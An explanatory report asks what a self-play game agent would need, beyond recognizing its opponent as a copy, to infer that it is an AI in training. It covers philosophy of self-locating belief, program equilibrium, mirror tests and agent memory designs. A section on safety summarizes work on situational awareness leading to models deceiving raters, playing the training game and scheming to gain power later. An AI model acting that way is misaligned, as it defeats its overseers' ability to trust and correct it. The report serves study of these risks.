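# From recognizing a copy of oneself to knowing that one is an AI in training

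## The question and the ideas it needs

Self-play trains a game-playing program against itself or an earlier version of itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) counts it among four technologies behind programs that play chess and Go better than the strongest humans. A famous example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Suppose that an agent trained this way becomes capable enough to work out who its opponent is. In copy recognition, the agent represents its opponent as running the same decision rule as itself, and so predicts the opponent's moves by computing what it would do in the same position.

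Such an agent has found out something true about its situation, but not that it is software, that somebody started the program, that the games so far were meant to change it, or even that there is anything besides the game. What more would it need to conclude that it is a machine-learning system under training, and could it get that from inside the game? Little has been written on this exact question. Some work covers self-play as engineering and other work covers what language models know about themselves, but much of the argument that connects the two has to be new.

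### A small game

Reinforcement learning is learning from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject introduces self-play in its first exercise, which is quoted in a statistics forum question, *self play in reinforcement learning*. Readers consider what would happen if a tic-tac-toe learner played against itself, with both sides learning, and whether it would end up choosing its moves differently.

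The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here the agent observes nine squares, each holding an X, an O or nothing, and picks an empty one. A neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the policy. At first, the weights are random and the play is nearly random.

An episode is one game, from the empty board to a win or a full board. The network picks a square for X. The training program then shows it the board from O's side, the same network picks a square for O, and so on for at most nine moves. At the end, the program assigns a reward, say +1 to the winner, −1 to the loser and 0 to each side in a draw. It then adjusts the weights to make the winner's moves slightly more probable in those positions and the loser's slightly less. Before the next episode, the board is cleared, and usually the agent's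 short-term memory is too, but the weights carry over.

In the arrangement just described, the reward is a number used by the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the network never receives it as an input. Designers can also give the network this number, and whether they do affects what the agent could infer.

"Episode" has a second sense in the safety literature. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses it for the span of time whose consequences training actively pressures a model to care about. That span may differ from the natural-looking unit that engineers call an episode, such as a game of chess. In this report, "episode" always means the game.

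Systems differ in who the opponent is. The forum question distinguishes between two learners, each with its own estimate of how good a position is, and one learner that plays both sides using a single estimate. "My opponent is me" is strictly true only of the single learner. The textbook chapter *14.7 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* explains how one estimate can serve both sides. When one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, a single number describes the position, and one side tries to raise it while the other tries to lower it.

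In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the term self-play to include play against snapshots, which are frozen copies of the policy from earlier in training. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), each agent met a random player for the first 250,000 time steps, and after that a randomly chosen snapshot at the start of every episode. The system in *SkyNet* (2026), which plays the card game Skyjo, drew 70% of its self-play opponents from the current policy and 30% from a pool of past versions, because training against the latest version alone can collapse or oscillate. If an agent in that position assumed that its opponent was itself, it would be right about 70% of the time and roughly right the rest of the time. The opponent's play also changes as training goes on, which engineers call nonstationarity.

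Tic-tac-toe stands in for a case that is harder to picture, in which the learner can be as capable as we like but all of its experience has this same structure. A tic-tac-toe network itself doesn't have beliefs in any interesting sense.

### Situational awareness

The safety literature calls the missing knowledge situational awareness. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra uses the term for a cluster of skills that include an agent's ability to refer to itself and make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, to understand the outside forces that shaped it, and to understand where it stands relative to others who may have power over it. These skills come in degrees. Cotra ranks scripted video game characters lowest, since they show no sign of awareness of a world outside the game. Laboratory mice rank higher because they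 plausibly have some sense of self and may broadly understand that humans control their surroundings, but they almost certainly have no notion of science or of the experiment they are in. Dogs and schoolchildren rank higher still.

The mouse is a better comparison for a self-play agent than a scripted character, which does not learn. The mouse learns a great deal without understanding the purpose of the setup it is in.

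Carlsmith defines a situationally aware model more narrowly, as one that understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the objective world. He divides this information into two sorts. One is general information about the world, including how machine learning works. The other is self-locating information, which is about which thing in that world the model is, and where and when it exists. A belief of this second sort is called a self-locating belief.

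Carlsmith has in mind language models, which learn huge amounts of general information but may not apply it to themselves. A self-play agent that recognizes its copy is in nearly the opposite position. It already has a modest self-locating belief (that the other player runs on its own policy), but it has almost no general information to connect that belief to.

Cotra imagines a model called Alex, trained on a wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research, and expects "I am a machine learning model" to be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. Cotra expects this because human raters supply much of Alex's reward, its tasks include programming and machine-learning research, and it can read about its own design. None of this is true of the tic-tac-toe agent, so Cotra's confidence does not carry over to game agents.

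### Five claims in one

For an agent that has to infer that "I am a machine-learning system under training", it is more useful to treat this as five beliefs rather than one. The division is original to this discussion.

1. I change over time.
2. The changes follow from how well I score.
3. My world is a bounded artifact.
4. Something outside it made it and me for a purpose.
5. The method is machine learning.

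People often hold some of these ideas without the others. A child learning chess can know that she is getting better, and that her losses have something to do with it, without having a view on whether her world is an artifact. Someone who believes that God made a finite world to test souls accepts that the world is an artifact with a maker and a purpose, but may never have heard of a neural network.

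To grasp the claim about a bounded artifact, an agent would have to conclude that the board ends where it does because somebody made it that way. Noticing that there are nine squares is not enough, since an agent could know all of the few thousand positions that can arise in tic-tac-toe and still take the nine squares to be everything there is. The claim about method is the most demanding. An agent could be sure that somebody was shaping it without knowing how. To understand how, it would need something like the idea of a rule with adjustable numbers, and of an automatic procedure that uses a score to adjust them.

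The agent must also understand that each claim is about itself. *Self-Awareness*, a taxonomy that a researcher at OpenAI drew up in 2022, separates self-knowledge, which is knowing facts about a system that happens to be oneself, from self-location, which is knowing that the system is oneself. One of its invented examples, OracleBot, is a language model that can recite a great deal about the model named OracleBot but never connects any of it to its own predictions. (Byrnes, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes deliberately building a system with no concept of "me", for safety.) Another, GamerFriend, plays video games and chats with the other players. It locates itself well, since it becomes chattier as soon as somebody mentions that its reward now favors longer conversations. But its makers removed the facts about neural networks from its training data, and it believes real life is another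 game world.

A belief is about oneself when it changes what one expects to experience and what one does. In the tic-tac-toe example, an agent playing O with some record of past games might notice that O now blocks threats it used to miss, and treat this only as a fact about O. To have learned that it is itself changing, the agent must also expect its own later replies to be different.

### Why safety researchers care

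A model that understands its training can aim for a high score. Cotra calls this playing the training game: the model makes its behavior look as good as possible to the people rating it, and deceives them when that helps. Carlsmith studies a more specific worry, that a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance of this at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that is goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat more capable than humans. His three prerequisites are situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the episode, and a belief that scoring well now will serve those goals.

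The later steps cannot happen without this awareness, so Carlsmith thinks that avoiding it is an important path to explore. He thinks that learning to detect its arrival would also help, since developers could then work on a model's goals before it has any reason to hide them. He does not count on avoiding it, though, because the more sophisticated a model is, the harder it is to stop it from inferring whatever its designers left out. Cotra agrees, and adds that censoring every clue would remove most of the model's economic value. It is also unclear how much a model must know before the danger starts. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide, without knowing who it is or what the date is, that scoring well now and learning more later will probably serve its goals better. In terms of the five-part division, such a model could know that its score shapes it and that something outside it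 set the score, without knowing that the method is machine learning.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to confine what a system thinks about. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything outside those subjects. A model that has never modeled people should be much worse at tricking them. Hubinger also expects such a model to be easier to keep safe, because modeling an agent makes a model more likely to become agentic itself. He acknowledges that a model confined to these subjects could still create other models that are not, and that a system that cannot think about people cannot help align later systems to them.

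Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and the plan looks good to the people checking it. If the AI has no model of human judgment, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has one, the plan may look good because the AI has learned what people approve of, so the check is no longer independent. Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs do more harm in a system that has a model of what people value, and that modeling humans is close to manipulating them. They concede that it is unclear how to use an AI without human models, and that even abstract tasks contain a little information about the people who set them. They suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learns from human text and video.

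Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later debated this with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was oversight. He thought it might be feasible to tell a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but saw almost no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Shah agreed that modeling people is close to manipulating them, and came to accept that feedback on a system's reasoning, rather than its results, gives it extra information about humans. But he thought systems without human models would probably be uncompetitive, and that human oversight of ordinary systems was far more likely to succeed. He also expected the confinement to fail for sufficiently intelligent systems, because one that sought resources would have reason to learn about the outside world, including people. Garrabrant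 was dissatisfied with every available plan and wanted to keep this neglected one open, but he did not claim that it would probably work or that anyone should rely on it forever. Much of their disagreement was about how well oversight would go.

Garrabrant's plain example of an AI without human models was a Go program. Both men were warier of reasoning about agents in general, which Garrabrant thought was less dangerous than reasoning about humans but may be unavoidable in a powerful system. This worry applies directly to self-play. A system that only proves theorems might never need to model an agent, but one that learns tic-tac-toe or Go by self-play meets an opponent in every episode and gains by predicting it, even if its designers have kept everything human out of its world. The opponent is also the system itself, so an agent that has recognized the opponent as a copy can treat what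 it learns about how the opponent plays, and perhaps how it changes, as information about itself.

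## What the belief "my opponent is me" contains and leaves out

An agent can treat its opponent as a copy of itself in weaker or stronger ways. The three ways described here, and their names, are original to this report.

In projection, the agent predicts the opponent by working out what it would do in the opponent's position. People often do this with strangers. A chess player wondering whether her opponent will take a pawn may imagine turning the board around, without assuming anything about who her opponent is. A tic-tac-toe network could likewise learn to apply its own way of choosing moves to the position O is about to face, because this predicts O well. The network would not need to represent why this works.

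In matching, the agent represents that reason. It has some idea of the rule behind X's moves and the rule behind O's, and it takes them to be the same. If O leaves a certain threat unblocked, the agent concludes that X would leave it unblocked too.

In identification, the agent believes "that is me". It thinks O's moves come from the same rule it is now using to choose its own move. When O leaves the threat unblocked, the agent expects to miss such threats too, and may recheck the board before moving.

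Matching doesn't include identification. Imagine a network that only watches tic-tac-toe games and predicts each next move. After enough games, it might work out that X and O play by the same rule. Suppose engineers then connect its predictions to the board, so that both players make whatever move it predicts. All the moves are now the network's own, and its belief about X and O is still true, but it has no reason to think of either player as itself.

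### The shopper and the two gods

Philosophers have described this gap in people. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) tells of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have led him to check his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

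A variant of the story comes closer to self-play. There are mirrors at both ends of the counter, and Perry sees himself in one of them but takes the figure for another shopper in the next aisle. He can now see the culprit and correctly believes "he is making a mess", so he speeds up to catch him.

Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess. Shoppers who would say "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same state, and that state explains why each checks their own cart. On this view, an agent with matching and an agent with identification could believe the same thing about the same two players and still act differently.

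In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) treats all belief as first-person belief, in which the believer ascribes a property to himself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in a given world shares that sort of property, but other properties, such as being on the sixth floor of a library, belong to only some of its inhabitants. Lewis imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, even though they have no more propositions to learn.

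An agent can still get from "X and O play by the same rule" to "O plays by my rule" if it starts with a suitable first-person belief. Lewis gives an example borrowed from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Reading alone can't tell him who or where he is, but he can also look around. If the books convince him that exactly one person is in surroundings like the ones he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, he can combine this with his small first-person belief about what he is seeing and work out who and where he is.

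A self-play agent can tell which player it is from the board, because the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move. An agent that models the game at all therefore has a basis for the belief "I am X this time." If it also believes that X and O play by the same rule, then "O plays by my rule" follows. Identifying itself as one of the players is a separate step, but probably a small one for an agent that is playing the game.

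Some philosophers doubt that "I" is special. They think these puzzles are instances of a more general one, in which a person believes something about an object under one description but not under another. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explained what he had meant by "essential indexical" and maintained that such indexicals exist in that sense. This dispute matters little for the game agent, because even if the sceptics are right, an agent can know that X and O share a rule and still lack the further belief that makes it check its own moves.

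### Programs that recognize their own source code

None of this requires the agent to know what kind of thing it is. The cleanest demonstration is a very short program.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers two programmers who each submit a program to a shared computer. Each program determines whether the public can use its owner's disk space. Both owners do better if both allow it than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other allows it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in the ordinary one-shot version, refusing is better whatever the other side does. But Tennenholtz points out that a program is also a file that other programs can read, so a programmer can submit one that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise.

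Each side gets *a* when both cooperate and *d* when both defect, where *a* is larger than *d*. If both programmers submit the program above, the texts match and each gets *a*. A programmer who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most *d*. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a single round.

This program recognizes a copy more reliably than any self-play agent could, because it compares the full text. Yet it has nothing that could count as a view about who wrote it, what a program is, or why there is a game. A self-play agent normally sees its opponent's moves but not its opponent's weights, so it would have to infer sameness from play. If a program that reads its entire source code can recognize a copy without knowing what it is itself, so can an agent that has only noticed a familiar style of play.

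Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any number of players, and the extension contains a small version of the problem of the two gods. All the players submit the same text, but each has to do something different, such as play a particular part in the agreed plan or in punishing a player who departs from it. A program can't find out which part is its own by comparing texts, because the texts are identical. It therefore uses a variable, MY INDEX, that stands for the number of the player using it. In tic-tac-toe self-play, the side from which the network sees the board provides the same information.

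Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the text-matching program CliqueBot and trace it to work by Howard and McAfee. They criticize it as brittle because two CliqueBots that encode their source code differently defect against each other, although they clearly amount to the same program. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

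When FairBot meets FairBot, the outcome isn't obvious, because each program is looking for a proof that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

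The argument doesn't depend on One and Two being the same program. Barasz and colleagues call that fact "a tidy logical accident", and FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. Another program, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate without recognizing each other as copies, though someone who watched them do so repeatedly might easily conclude that they had. This is a reason for caution about inferring copy recognition from an agent's behavior.

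A simpler idea that resembles projection is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. When two programs both do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. An agent that projects itself onto its opponent in tic-tac-toe doesn't have this problem, because every move it imagines fills a square, so the chain of "what would I do if it did what I would do" ends after at most nine moves.

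Identifying the opponent as oneself might make a difference in the prisoner's dilemma that matching alone does not. An agent that believes "that is me" can reason that its opponent will decide whatever it decides, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. Barasz and colleagues trace a version of this argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Hofstadter called it superrationality, and it remains controversial among decision theorists. In tic-tac-toe, an agent gains nothing from this reasoning, because one player's win is the other's loss.

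### Chimpanzees and mirrors

CliqueBot checks whether its opponent's code matches its own, without identifying the opponent as itself. Animals that recognize themselves in a mirror, by contrast, seem to have at least some form of the belief "that is me" but not much else.

In the 1960s the psychologist Gordon Gallup noticed that most animals treat their reflection as another animal, and threaten it or approach it as a playmate. One chimpanzee, however, used the mirror to groom parts of his body that he could not otherwise see. *Simian Selves* recounts how Gallup turned this into an experiment with four wild-born chimpanzees, published in 1970. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* describes the standard form of the test. Experimenters let an animal get used to a mirror, then anesthetize the animal and mark its face. Once it recovers, they let it see the mirror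 again, and it passes if it touches the marks. A good test also checks that it touches them only when the mirror is there.

An animal that touches the mark on its own forehead, not the one in the mirror, has done what Perry's shopper failed to do when he saw his reflection. Researchers disagree about how much more it has done. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* argues that learning by association can hardly explain passing the test, because animals touch the mark smoothly without training or trial and error. But *Wild recognition*, a study of wild baboons, points out that "self-awareness" is an ambiguous term, and *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* separates recognizing one's body from understanding one's own mental states. The test's results also don't fit well with other evidence of consciousness. According to *Through the looking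 glass*, a dolphin study, carrion crows fail the mark test but show the same behavioral and electrical signs of conscious perception as people.

Cleaner fish, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones, also pass the mirror test, which has sharpened the debate. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* reports that Gallup and Anderson accept only the evidence from chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans. Researchers also disagree about whether self-awareness comes in degrees. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* takes the fish's response to photographs of themselves as a sign that they have a mental image of their own face, and credits them with "private self-awareness". It also argues that many failures prove little, since an animal may not notice the mark, may not care about it, or may be unable to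 reach it.

The dispute does not need to be settled for copy recognition, because even the most generous reading credits the animal with very little of what a self-play agent would need. Nobody thinks the fish knows that it is a fish, or that someone marked it to see how it would react. A chimpanzee can know that the face in the mirror is its own without any idea of primates, anesthetics or experiments.

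A mirror makes recognition easier in one respect, because the reflection moves exactly when the animal does, so the animal can test it by raising an arm. An opponent in self-play faces a different position and replies in its own turn, so the agent has to compare the opponent's moves with what it would have done in the same position. Good moves are poor evidence of a copy, since any two strong players will block an obvious threat. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because if the opponent keeps falling into the same unusual trap as the agent, a natural explanation is that both follow the same rule. Copy recognition could therefore get harder as the agent approaches perfect play, at least in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, where all perfect players look much alike.

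### Where the first "I" comes from

Lingens needed some first-person belief to start from. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Byrnes denied that a system without one could arrive at "that is me" just by gathering enough facts. He argued that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, just as Hume held that no "ought" follows from an "is". Byrnes imagines a system that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and learns about the world by predicting hidden pieces of data. Like OracleBot, it could read about itself, in this case in the news, and never realize that it was the system described.

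Byrnes cited a traditional reinforcement-learning agent as an example of the opposite, because its model of the world has a special place for its own actions. This is plausible for an agent that plans by predicting what would follow from each move it could make. It is less clear for a bare policy network, which turns a position into a move and may not model its actions at all. But an agent capable enough to work out who its opponent is presumably plans, and so has the starting point that Lingens had.

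In the comments, Rohin Shah disagreed about systems that only predict. He wrote that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Two of Byrnes's three examples of self-unaware systems were a future descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm like the human neocortex. Shah thought both could well turn out to be self-aware, and said the neocortex example sounded like a description of humans. He agreed that an oracle with no idea of itself would probably avoid the dangers that come with agency, but objected that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a given system would be one.

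The remaining example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis about its data and could run only on an impossible computer. Byrnes had first written that a hypercomputer using it to predict the internet would never arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". Shah pointed out that this case is odd for an unrelated reason. The method considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot contain an exact model of itself. Byrnes then added a correction saying that the hypercomputer's job is to select a predictive algorithm, and that whether the selected algorithm is self-aware is a separate question with no obvious answer.

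Byrnes made a further concession a few weeks later in a follow-up post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He wrote that cutting a system off from information about itself would probably make it worse at modeling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. The Humean claim may still be logically right, but Shah argues that training could produce a self-model anyway, because a self-model is useful and the system doesn't have to deduce it.

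In the same comment thread, Byrnes distinguishes events inside an algorithm, such as a clever chess move, from the physical events that carry them out, such as transistors switching. A chess program can plan far ahead, but only through events on the board. To plan through physical events, it would need a model of the physical world and the knowledge that events in its algorithm are connected to events in that world. A self-play agent can therefore have a working concept of "I" as the player that makes moves, wins and loses, without knowing that this "I" runs on hardware.

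### Copy recognition and the five claims

Suppose the tic-tac-toe agent correctly concludes that its opponent is itself. It now believes that the rule behind O's moves is the same as the rule behind its own. That would be equally true if the rule had never changed and never would, so the agent has not learned that the rule changes over time, let alone that the changes depend on its score. It also hasn't learned how such rules come about, so it is no closer to the idea of machine learning.

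The claims that the world is a bounded artifact and that something made it for a purpose look more promising, but inferring them from an exact copy of oneself depends on having other players to compare. A chess player who found that her opponent shared her every habit and blind spot would suspect that somebody had arranged it, because she has met other people and knows how much they differ. The self-play agent has met nobody else. For all it knows, every player plays the same way, much as every electron has the same charge, and nobody arranged it. Near-copies also occur in nature without anyone intending them, as with identical twins.

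So copy recognition establishes none of the five. It does let the agent apply to itself some of what it learns about its opponent. If O is bad at spotting threats along the diagonal, X has the same weakness, because the same rule chooses both players' moves. But X learns nothing about itself from the fact that O moved second and is now losing, since that is specific to O's seat in this game. When the opponent is a snapshot, the agent learns what it used to be like, though it may not realize that the description is out of date.

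Watching O can show the agent weaknesses of its own that it could hardly find by looking inward, because a player who overlooks a threat doesn't notice the mistake but does notice when the opponent makes it. The agent could also infer from O's play that it is itself changing. If O once fell for a trap and no longer does, the agent has presumably improved in a similar way. To notice this, however, it would have to remember how O played in earlier games.

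## Resets, memory and what an agent can know of its own past

The tic-tac-toe agent's design determines what it can remember of earlier games. An agent can get facts about training from three sources: its current observations, its short-term memory, and its weights.

### Observations, memory and weights

An agent's observations are whatever its designers feed into the network at each move. In tic-tac-toe, the empty board at the start of a game contains no information about the previous game. The agent can learn about training from its observations only if the designers include such information or if training visibly changes the game itself, such as when the opponent plays better than before.

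Short-term memory is the information the network carries from one step to the next. In a recurrent network, this is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the new observation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it is the context, a stored sequence of recent inputs that the network can access directly. Either kind could hold the fact that O fell for a certain trap two games ago, but only if the training program did not clear it at the resets in between.

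The weights survive every reset, so they may look like the best place to find out about the past, but they don't store episodes. The training rule from the tic-tac-toe example, written out, shows why. For each move *a* that the network made in position *s*, the program changes the weights *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *α* · *R* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *R* is the result of the game (+1 or −1), *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the move, and *α* is a small step size. The last factor is the direction that makes the move more probable, so a win shifts the weights in that direction and a loss shifts them in the opposite direction. The program then discards the game. After a million games, the weights are their starting values plus the sum of millions of small changes, and the individual changes can't be recovered from that sum. A strong preference for the center square could come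 from many wins after moves there or from many losses after moves elsewhere.

Some training programs store old games and train the agent on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. But the agent can't look up those games while it is playing.

The network's input also doesn't include its own weights. It uses them to turn a position into a move, but this doesn't let it recall the training that shaped them. Nor can the agent infer from its skill that it was trained. Someone with amnesia who found she could play the piano well would conclude that she had once had lessons, because she knows how people learn the piano. An agent that finds itself good at tic-tac-toe doesn't know how agents become good at it, so for all it can tell, it has always been good.

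Some evidence suggests that weights keep a trace of when training happened. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six sets of questions about famous people under made-up names, one set after another. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed further questions about these names. From this activity, a simple classifier distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. After the model had trained for thirty more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

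With extra training, the model itself could report the stage at which it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy. But the researchers knew the right answers and trained the model on them. A game agent might carry a similar trace, for example of openings it used to play, but nothing in the game would teach it that the trace relates to time.

### Four designs

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that the program's network receives the last eight board positions and the color it is playing. In chess and shogi it also receives the number of moves so far. Early in a game, the slots for missing positions are blank. The input therefore shows that a game has just begun, but contains no information about previous games. Designers have little reason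 to give the network more memory, at least in chess. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the current position captures the full state of the game, and adding earlier positions improves play only marginally.

A recurrent agent is more useful in games where players can't see everything, because it can remember what has gone out of view. If the training program wipes the agent's hidden state after each episode, the agent can remember the whole current game but nothing earlier, and it can't detect the reset.

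Meta-learning agents can carry information across a reset. Designers train them on many environments so that they learn to adapt quickly to a new one. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method in which the agent plays several episodes in the same environment, for example a maze whose layout and target stay fixed. The literature has conflicting names for such a run of episodes, so this report calls it a block. The agent's hidden state carries over from each episode to the next, and the program clears it only when it moves the agent to a new environment. The inputs include the agent's last action, its last reward and a flag that signals the end of each episode. In small mazes, successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. The agent had evidently carried something across the reset, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and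 searched for it again.

More recent agents remember in other ways. AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), acts in a simulated 3D world and can observe how many attempts remain in the block and how much time is left in the current one. The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) starts each episode with a fresh detailed memory but keeps a summary of every finished episode in the block. By default it consults these summaries as an unordered set, so it could know that a corridor is a dead end without knowing whether it learned this in the last episode or five episodes ago. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the full transcript of its earlier attempts at the same game, and limited it to three attempts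 so that the transcript would fit in the context.

However, the episodes that such an agent remembers may contain no training. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RL² updates the weights only once per block. The weights stay fixed within a block and change between blocks, when the program also wipes the agent's memory. An RL² agent could correctly conclude that it gets better from one episode to the next, but any improvement it can recall comes from its memory and not from training.

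The fourth design puts information about training into the agents' observations. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent per soldier. They wanted to use experience replay, which means training on stored games, but old games were misleading because the teammates had played differently then. So they gave each agent a "fingerprint" of two extra inputs, the number of the training iteration and the exploration rate. The exploration rate is the chance that the program replaces the agent's preferred move with a random one to try things out. It fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Networks without memory played dramatically better with the fingerprint. They correctly learned to predict better results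 from the same starting position when the exploration rate was low.

Each iteration added one new episode, so the iteration number was in effect a count of episodes. No other design here gives the agent such direct information about training, but the agent isn't told what the number means. To the agent, it is just a quantity that correlates with better or worse results. The agent also can't see it rise, because the number stays the same throughout an episode and the agent doesn't remember the previous one.

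Agents with a recurrent network gained less from the fingerprint, because their hidden state already indicated roughly how far training had got. Foerster and colleagues found that a simple linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly well from the hidden state halfway through a battle, even when the agent had no fingerprint. Early in training the agent and its allies make many random-looking moves, and the hidden state reflects this. Wiping the memory at each reset therefore doesn't hide the stage of training. Still, the hidden state may represent only how erratic the play is in that battle, which the researchers could translate into a stage of training because they had set the exploration schedule.

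The weights carry over in all four designs. The table compares the other two channels.

| Design | What it observes | What its short-term memory covers | Could it detect a reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style network | Current and recent positions, color, move count | Nothing beyond those positions | No, though it can tell that a game has just begun |
| Recurrent agent wiped each episode | The current view | The current game | No |
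| Meta-learning agent, as in Duan and colleagues | The current view, last action, last reward, end-of-episode flag | All episodes in the block | Yes within a block, but not when a block ends |
| Agent with a fingerprint, as in Foerster and colleagues | The current view, iteration number, exploration rate | Nothing, or the current game | Only indirectly, if it understood the iteration number as a count of games |

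### Resets as evidence

Suppose the tic-tac-toe agent remembers many games. It will notice that play stops when somebody wins or the board is full, and that the board is then empty again. In other environments it would also see some episodes end without any cause in the game, because designers often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how a time limit affects an agent that can't tell how much time is left. Situations that differ only in the time remaining look identical to the agent, so episodes seem to end at random. How often they seem to end in a given place depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent stays in its starting position for a whole episode of *T* steps, the episode appears to end there with probability 1/*T* at each step, but if it always moves away at once, the episode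 never ends there. Such an agent could easily form a false theory, such as that some places are deadly.

The paper's simplest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't learn this and does best by never jumping, but one that observes the remaining time can. If the limit never varies, an agent with memory could also count the steps itself. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, agents that observed the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end to gain a little distance, which the researchers call a "photo finish".

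The diving robot needs only a learned link between a low countdown and a dive to act as if it knew the episode was about to end. Its weights can store that link without storing any of the episodes that produced it. Weights can therefore carry regularities about resets, but whether they do depends on the training method. When designers use time limits only to give the agent more varied experience, the program can estimate the reward that would have followed the cutoff instead of counting it as zero. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot this way with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, as though the cutoffs had never happened.

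Training would explain the identical starts and abrupt endings that an agent remembers, but so would other hypotheses. The world might have a natural cycle, as the tide clears a beach twice a day. Or the agent might be playing in a tournament. Every tournament chess game starts from the same position, and a clock ends some of them, but nobody adjusts the players' brains between rounds. AlphaZero's training program declared a draw when a chess game ran too long, which would look to the agent like another rule of chess.

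A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly identical starts have a probability of 0.99 in training, 0.99 in a tournament, and 0.1 in a world with a natural cycle. The ratio of training to tournament is 1, so the evidence doesn't help the agent distinguish them. The ratio of training to natural cycle is about 10, so the evidence substantially favors training over a natural cycle.

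But the figure of 0.1 comes from people who have seen tides and know that no two are exactly alike. An agent whose only world has always returned to exactly the same state has no reason to think that nature is less exact than that. Cutoffs at round numbers have the same weakness as evidence. Several of the robot simulations in Pardo and colleagues' paper stop after 1,000 steps, which would suggest a deliberate choice only to an agent that counts in tens.

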